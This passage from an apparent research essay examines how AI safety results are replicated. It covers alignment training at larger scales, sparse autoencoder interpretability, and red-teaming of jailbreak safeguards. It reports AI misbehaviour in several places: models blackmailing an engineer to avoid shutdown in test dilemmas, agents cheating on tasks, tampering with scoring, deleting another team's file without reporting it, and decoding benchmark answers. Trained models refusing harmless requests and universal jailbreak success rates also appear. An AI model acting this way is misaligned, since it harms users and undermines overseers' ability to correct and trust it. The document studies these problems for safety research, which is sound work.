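Alignment methods found on small models, like capabilities methods, may fail on larger ones. To check whether theirs would, Chen and colleagues reran the training programs on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted in all ten cases. In four of them, the larger model also came from a different family, which suggests that those methods do not depend on the quirks of one developer's models.

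Each retest shows only whether a technique works at one more model size. The largest model in these retests has 14 billion parameters. A remedy for deception that works at two billion and nine billion parameters could still fail at 100 billion, for example because the larger model deceives people for different reasons or is better at recognising a test. Researchers could extrapolate from results at several sizes, but the trend might not continue.

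Chen and colleagues ran new searches on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, instead of retesting the methods found on the small ones. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, with eight H100 chips apiece, and tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. Running 30 to 50 benchmarks on every version would have taken too long, so each version got its score from a Petri audit of 548 conversations. The average harm rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the 32B model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the 72B model, so the agents can still find improvements at this size. Nobody has shown that a method found on a two-billion-parameter model works on one with 72 billion. The audit also no longer provided an independent check, because the agents were trying to improve its score.

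Getting answers also took more compute on the larger models. Each of these runs had about 16,000 chip-hours available, or about 47 for every version scored on the 32B model and 71 for every version scored on the 72B model. On the small models, each method had half an hour of training.

The leading AI systems are probably much larger than Qwen2.5-72B, though their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as Qwen2.5-72B, but it uses only about 32 billion of them at a time, so even the models' sizes are hard to compare.

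Chen and colleagues' test closest to the frontier used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, to improve it by creating training data, much as a weaker model helps train a stronger one in weak-to-strong experiments. In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of data, and the best one closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, closes 72%.

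This comparison favours Sonnet 5, which picked its best attempt using the same audit that measured its success. Chen and colleagues also measured only ten failures, while Anthropic's training presumably had other aims. They did not test whether the gains from any of their methods survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that commercial models usually go through.

### Transfer to new situations

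A model in use will also meet situations that its alignment training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this by placing models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is an agent with access to a company's email, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and could blackmail the engineer to prevent this. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

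The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. They got the same improvement with three million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million by using a different kind of dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

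The two datasets did equally well on the original test, but the model trained to give advice did best on a broader automated assessment of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on audits that the researchers had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate is near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive this training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can leave a developer worse informed, because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

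They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, along with stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for the question Chen and colleagues left open, but the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the model harmless. Months of training on programming tasks might have a different effect.

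A method's success can also depend on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. They found that the models could end up with different values. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another model of the same size.

Other researchers at Anthropic are cautious about transfer in general. Jack Lindsey, in the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where the successes followed several weaker attempts and surprised the researchers. Developers can find out by running more tests whether a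 particular method transfers to a particular set of new situations. But they have to choose those situations, and they can't list everything a model will encounter.

### Cheating rates as a public measurement

Most of the results so far come from people who developed the model or the training method. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company tests each new release and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

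*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

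Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Repeated measurements of this kind can steadily produce outcome labels. For example, before Google releases its next model, forecasters could predict whether it will cheat in fewer than 5% of runs, and Gray Swan's result would settle the question soon after the release. This would produce far fewer labels than capabilities research does, because developers release a limited number of new models each year. It is also hard to learn from the results which training methods work, because developers change many things between releases and keep most of them secret.

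The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counted attempts to cheat in tests of cybersecurity skills. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, describes finding cheating in all its capability evaluations. The Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates for five models, each from 475 runs, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The difference between these two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%, could easily be.

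Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an early version of a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. A model's rate can also change with the behaviour of other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated as well. A company that plans to use hundreds of agents together therefore can't rely much on a low rate measured for an agent working alone.

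### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A model can score higher on a safety benchmark without behaving more safely. The influential paper *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that the two often rose together. A test of truthfulness, for example, may mostly reward a model for knowing more facts. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

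This objection is weaker against experiments that compare the same model before and after alignment training. The models Chen and colleagues trained did not become generally more capable, and they became worse at following instructions, so extra capability can't explain their better safety scores. Not every safety measure rises with capability, either. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that the researchers attributed cheating to training techniques. But AISI compared only a few models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

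A different problem is that training a model to improve a particular benchmark may change little except the score. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others for the same failure. It closed 69.4% on the hidden benchmark, so anyone relying on that one extra test would have concluded that the method worked in general.

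They repeated this with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods had almost no effect on three other benchmarks. Many methods got high scores by making the model refuse more requests of any kind. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Extra checks can rule out a shortcut like this once researchers know about it. In the run on the 32B model, a check for excessive refusals excluded the version with the highest safety score, which had closed about twice as much of the gap as the eventual winner. Another check caught models that had started to produce nonsense, which the audit would otherwise have rated as harmless.

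Chen and colleagues also examined whether better benchmark scores went with better behaviour in the audits. For two failures, they audited four methods from different places in the benchmark ranking, using three-turn conversations. Lower ratings mean safer behaviour.

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
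| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For both failures, the methods in the middle of the ranking were much safer than those at the bottom, so the benchmarks measure something that matters outside them. But the top-ranked methods were little or no better than those in the middle, and one method with a slightly positive benchmark score made the model more deceptive. The top-ranked method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the audit rating by less than two points. The scales are not equivalent, because the audit rates the worst moment in a conversation, but a developer who saw only the 82% would be too optimistic. With only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the benchmarks had stopped being informative or the small models had become about as safe as they could.

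People and language models often miss cheating when they review an agent's work. To address this, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds opportunities to cheat to a set of programming tasks, designed so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This makes the measured rate of cheating more trustworthy, although it covers only the planted opportunities.

Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. MIRI describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. A model could recognise a safety test in the same way. Private questions like Gray Swan's make recognition harder. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments had a similar safeguard, since both models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A model might still notice that a situation looks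 artificial.

In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any version that showed more awareness of being in a test than the original. Their audit rated this awareness from what the model wrote, and both original models scored almost exactly 1, the lowest possible rating. The check would catch a model that wrote about being tested, but it would miss one that recognised the test without mentioning it. Researchers would need evidence from inside the model to detect that.

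## Replications in interpretability

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, at each layer for every token it processes. Interpretability researchers can record these vectors but can't read them directly, because a single position in the list is often active for several unrelated subjects.

The sparse autoencoder, the most popular tool for making sense of large models, is a small network that splits a model's activity into many parts, each meant to stand for one concept. Two teams, one at Anthropic and one at Conjecture, introduced it for language models in 2023, as agarriga recounts in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Other researchers have since repeated the best-known results, tried the method on random networks and audited the measures used to judge it.

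### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. A model could then represent far more concepts than the space has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions and only a few concepts matter at any one time.

An autoencoder takes in an activation vector **x** and gives each of its parts, called features, a strength of zero or more:

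*fᵢ*(**x**) = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + *bᵢ*)

It then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the features' directions **d**ᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ *fᵢ*(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ*(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. If a direction has length 1, using its feature at a strength of 0.5 adds 0.5λ to the penalty, so the total falls only if the reconstruction error drops by more than 0.5λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A newer design called TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

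The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to look for, so its features have no names. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active on other passages. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions. It measures how well the description fits the passages, but the large model might not use the feature even if its label scores well.

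### Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the vectors. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

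"Scaling Monosemanticity" claimed that many of the features its autoencoder found are interpretable. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another was active on errors in computer code, including a misspelt variable and a division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English.

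"Scaling Monosemanticity" claimed that researchers can steer Claude by fixing a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising the code-error feature made Claude report an error in a correct program, and lowering it made Claude ignore a real one.

Some features concerned deception, power-seeking and other dangers, which raised hopes that the method could help detect a dangerous model. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent lying without being deceptive. They also acknowledged having no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's actual computation.

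### The same experiments on Llama

Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the original model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated them on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using public autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled as mentions of coffee activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for sadness and for hypothetical statements also worked as labelled.

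Other features did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature for Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as discussions of climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Ronge and colleagues also found five coffee features in a single layer, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". They wrote ten phrases for each label and measured how active all five features were on every phrase. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have been the most active on its own phrases, but only two of the five were. A researcher trying to steer the model towards café culture could not have relied on the labels to pick the right feature.

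Steering was sensitive to small changes in strength. At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at 2. A coffee feature worked at 5, produced "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and began to damage the model's grammar at 8. Steering worked best in the middle layers and tended to make the output chaotic in early layers.

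These are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of features have bad labels. The autoencoders were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and a different language model wrote the labels. In the "coff" case, the feature's activity matched its effect on the output, so the label may have been the only thing wrong. But Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few failures are a concern in a safety tool if they are this easy to find.

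### Controls with random networks

If an autoencoder's features reflect what a model has learned, the autoencoder should do worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, then scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder.

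The scores were often similar, particularly for the larger models. This may be because a random network preserves some of the structure in the text. Any given word is rare and always enters the network as the same vector, so a feature can be active on that word alone and get an accurate label. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced every word's vector with fresh random numbers each time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

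The trained and random models did differ in a way that the label scores did not show. In the trained models, features from deeper layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, most features were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, but some features of trained models clearly reflect learning.

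Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

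| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. That is a large turn in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A stricter control keeps the directions completely fixed. It matched the fully trained autoencoder at detecting concepts (both scored 0.70 in one comparison), but it explained much less of the variance (0.58) and was worse at changing facts (about 0.6). Training therefore improves an autoencoder, but detecting concepts with a single feature is a poor way to measure the improvement.

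### Artificial data with known features

No one has a list of the true features of a language model, but researchers can make artificial data from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors by combining about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct number to use at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of these were common ones.

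An autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss most of the features behind it. This is worrying for safety, because a feature for deliberate deception might be rare. How far the result applies to language models is less clear, because the artificial features occurred independently. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs almost none, so recovery depends heavily on both the data and the design.

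Researchers can also use known features to check the measures themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing autoencoders. Two of its measures involve switching features off. One tests whether this removes a bias from a classifier, such as a tendency to assume that doctors are men, and the other tests whether it impairs recognition of one category without affecting others. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, so an untrained autoencoder would have looked better than a trained one. On artificial data, the bias measure gave worse autoencoders higher scores when it switched off many features.

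Most of the other measures were too noisy to distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each with three random seeds, and found that only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants. On several measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. Four of the seven reliable measures assess only reconstruction, which is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

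When the true features are known, autoencoder research starts to resemble capabilities research. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Claude worked alone to raise scores on an artificial benchmark. Claude found an algorithm in a 2010 paper, adapted it and raised the score by a few percentage points. But nobody had yet verified how well the improvements carry over to autoencoders for real language models.

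### Features that change with the random seed

Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would list everything a model represents, so that a developer could check the list for signs of danger. Such a list should not depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They matched features across each pair and counted a feature as shared if its weights and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, they shared 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one autoencoder. Many of these had good labels, so a single training run misses some interpretable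 features.

The implications for Anthropic's autoencoders are unclear. Anthropic used the older design with a penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK. But they also found that the overlap shrinks as autoencoders grow, and Anthropic's largest had about 250 times as many features as theirs.

A larger study suggests that the instability matters less than it first appeared to. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features. The labels of these unstable features also more often described fragments of words.

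Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the unstable features differed individually from run to run but together covered much the same region of the activation space. They pooled features from several runs to build autoencoders with more stable features and no apparent loss in reconstruction. The 75% cannot be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the model and the autoencoders were smaller and only the directions had to match.

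### Competition from simpler methods

For a developer, it may matter more whether autoencoders help with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used them to detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, including types of jailbreak not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activation vectors, worked clearly better. Because of this and other groups' negative results, the team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

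Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was not a good test, because a classifier based on a few features might be no better than a linear probe even if the autoencoder had split the model's activity perfectly. He also considers exhaustive, exact interpretability less important than others do, and thinks that if the field is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate results should be useful already. He sees most of the value in cases where there are no labelled examples, which a linear probe needs, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what the user believes. The DeepMind team replied that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

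Both sides agree that autoencoders can suggest things to investigate. The DeepMind team itself used one to find misleading patterns in its training data quickly, although it thinks simpler methods would probably have found them eventually. Interpretability tools also helped with some of the planted behaviours in AuditBench. Anthropic continues to work on autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describe a new type and call the technique "a valuable tool".

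In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks related to safety, which give quicker answers. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites the influential example of Anthropic using interpretability to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, a problem that behavioural tests alone could not solve.

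### How long the answers took

The table shows the time from each claim to its test. Anthropic made the first two claims in May 2024. The next four are assumptions that many researchers made about the method, and their times are also counted from May 2024.

| Claim | Test | Lag in months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders find interpretable features in large models | Ronge and colleagues, January 2026 | 20 | Recurs, but some labels are wrong |
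| Features can steer a model | Ronge and colleagues, January 2026 | 20 | Recurs, but is fragile |
| A good label score means the model learned the feature | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | 8 | Fails the control with random models |
| Different seeds give the same features | Paulo and Belrose, January 2025 | 8 | Fails, with 30% shared on Llama 3 8B |
| Features make better classifiers | Smith and colleagues, March 2025 | 10 | Fails for harmful requests |
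| Good reconstruction means the true features were found | Korznikov and colleagues, February 2026 | 21 | Fails on artificial data |
| SAEBench shows which autoencoder is better (July 2025) | Chanin, May 2026 | 10 | Fails for two measures, and most others are too noisy for close comparisons |
| Different seeds lead to different features (January 2025) | Gerasimov and colleagues, June 2026 | 17 | Partly revised on GPT-2 |

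The lags range from 8 to 21 months, whereas Chen and colleagues took about an hour to score each alignment method. Computing time explains little of the lags, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one chip to train each autoencoder. Most of the delay came before the experiments, when someone had to notice an untested assumption, design a control for it and find suitable open models. By the time Ronge and colleagues reported on steering, Anthropic had replaced Claude 3 Sonnet with several newer models, so the results came too late to inform any decision about that model.

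Some of these results are now as reliable as a benchmark score. Anyone can rerun Paulo and Belrose's comparison and should again find that about 30% of features match. Label scores do not reliably distinguish trained models from models with random weights, and two SAEBench measures can get worse as an autoencoder improves.

Researchers still don't know whether the model itself uses a given feature. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Templeton and colleagues have some better evidence. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, features for Los Angeles and California were active as intermediate steps. But the researchers had few examples this clear. We also don't know whether the method would expose a dangerous model, because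 none of the tests in the table examined this. Such a test would require a model known to be dangerous, or at least one trained to have a known hidden objective.

### Why the verdicts are partial

Programming benchmarks come with correct answers, but there is no agreed list of the concepts inside a language model. When an autoencoder misses a concept, researchers can therefore disagree about whether the method failed or the model has no such concept. For tasks whose relevant concepts are already known, Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed building a set of features from labelled examples and comparing the autoencoder with it. This works only for concepts that someone has thought of, and developers also want to find the ones nobody expected.

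Even the idea of a true feature is in doubt. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved surfaces instead of single directions. The months of the year, for example, might form a circle. An autoencoder would have to cover the circle with several straight directions, and many choices would be equally good. Two training runs could then find different features without either being wrong, and counting the features they share would not show that one was more correct than the other.

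Researchers also disagree about what a failed control means. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and later gave it a title that makes a narrower claim about the scores. If a measure is bad, its failure to distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one is weak evidence about either.

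A failed replication is also easier to dismiss when the original model is closed. A failure on Llama counts against Anthropic's claims only if similar models have similar features, which Ronge and colleagues had to assume. Anthropic could reply that larger autoencoders on a better model would have done better, and nobody outside the company can check.

### Replications as prediction questions

People have already bet on this research. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, listed ten things that Anthropic's 2024 paper might contain and gave a probability for each. After three had happened, someone opened a market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, with a one-year deadline and a requirement that the model be roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved "no" in June 2025. Several items required autoencoders to compete with other methods,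 but the market's description did not specify who would run the comparisons. The market's creator presumed the answer was no and gave traders a short time to object.

Replications make better questions if someone agrees beforehand to run them. Here are two that could work:

1. "Researchers train two TopK autoencoders on the feedforward network in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with 131,072 features, of which 32 are active per token. Both use the same eight billion tokens but different seeds. By 30 June 2027, will they share at least 40% of their features under Paulo and Belrose's definition?"

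2. "Researchers train one autoencoder on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and another on the same layer of a copy with all its parameters randomised by Heap and colleagues' method. They label 500 features from each. By 30 June 2027, will the average label score for the normal model be at least 0.05 higher?"

The full wording would name the training data, the software and the language models that write and check the labels. Each question would be void if a training run failed. Features that are never active should be left out of both tests, because they would lower the overlap in the first and could not be labelled in the second. The second question uses 500 features instead of Heap and colleagues' 100, so that a close result is less likely to depend on which features were chosen.

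Researchers could turn each question into hundreds by varying the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. Like pairs from a leaderboard, these questions would not be independent, because neighbouring layers would often give the same answer. A forecaster could still learn from them when to trust the measures, but not how to predict misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is closer to what developers need and much harder to score. The first answers could arrive within weeks of someone agreeing to pay for the chips.

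## Testing whether a safeguard withstands attack

A safeguard is meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies. In red-teaming, testers try to get past these safeguards. A jailbreak, or method of getting past them, is called universal if it works on most harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons.

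One working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be broken, but however many attacks fail, the next one might succeed. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that this is true of computer security generally, because observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. So nobody can refute the claim that a particular precaution is necessary. If a developer removes one of three filters and no attack gets through for a year, the removed filter might still have stopped an attack that nobody tried.

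The question "Is this safeguard robust?" can be answered "no" but never "yes", while "Will anyone break it within 90 days under these rules?" can be answered either way. The rules should name the exact version of the model and the safeguard, list the harmful requests, and define how detailed an answer must be to count as a break. They should also set a minimum number of participants or hours, since otherwise the answer could be "no" only because few people tried.

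### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 failures it is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

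A 1% success rate would still give an attacker who makes another 300 attempts a 95% chance of getting through. To show that this chance is at most 5%, testers would need about 17,500 failed attempts with no successes.

Real attacks also violate the assumptions. A thousand small variations on one bad idea are not independent attempts, because they will probably all fail together. Attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be better. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else's success rate can jump to nearly 100%. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. A fixed set of prompts, such as the jailbreak benchmarks Chen and colleagues used to score training methods, can't adapt to a new defence.

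*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of attacks matters. The nonprofit they work with, FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026. The team generated 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreaking techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as biology or hacking.

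| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert succeeded 12 times as often as random attacks on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so testing only random attacks would have badly underestimated the danger from this person. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the success rate of 0.3% for random combinations and 0.6% for ones this expert might choose. These bounds don't cover attackers who adjust to the model's replies, because Timm and colleagues left out such attacks. Their automatic grader also missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks when they checked it against human judgements, so it could have overlooked an attack near the 75% threshold.

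### Anthropic's public tests

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two large tests of a safeguard made of two extra models, one that screens users' requests and one that screens the replies. Anthropic trained both models on artificial examples based on a written list of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas.

In the first test, participants were offered up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that made a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version.

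Anthropic opened the lighter version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. On 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

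The result of this test depends on the exact question. The safeguard held for five days but not for seven. Four participants succeeded if any method counts, but only one did if the jailbreak must be universal. Anthropic called another of the four jailbreaks borderline, so the count also depends on who judges it. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, objected that the rules of the first test ignored partial jailbreaks, which could reveal serious gaps. All 339 people in Anthropic's count had passed the first question of the public test.

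The results don't show that the prototype was stronger than the lighter version. If both systems had the same underlying rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time.

The public test was easier for attackers than real misuse in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses. But a criminal could keep trying for longer than a week.

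### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the safeguard, starting with one built like the original. Participants again faced eight questions, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

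| Version | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads requests and replies together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers, with the larger checking what the smaller flags | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

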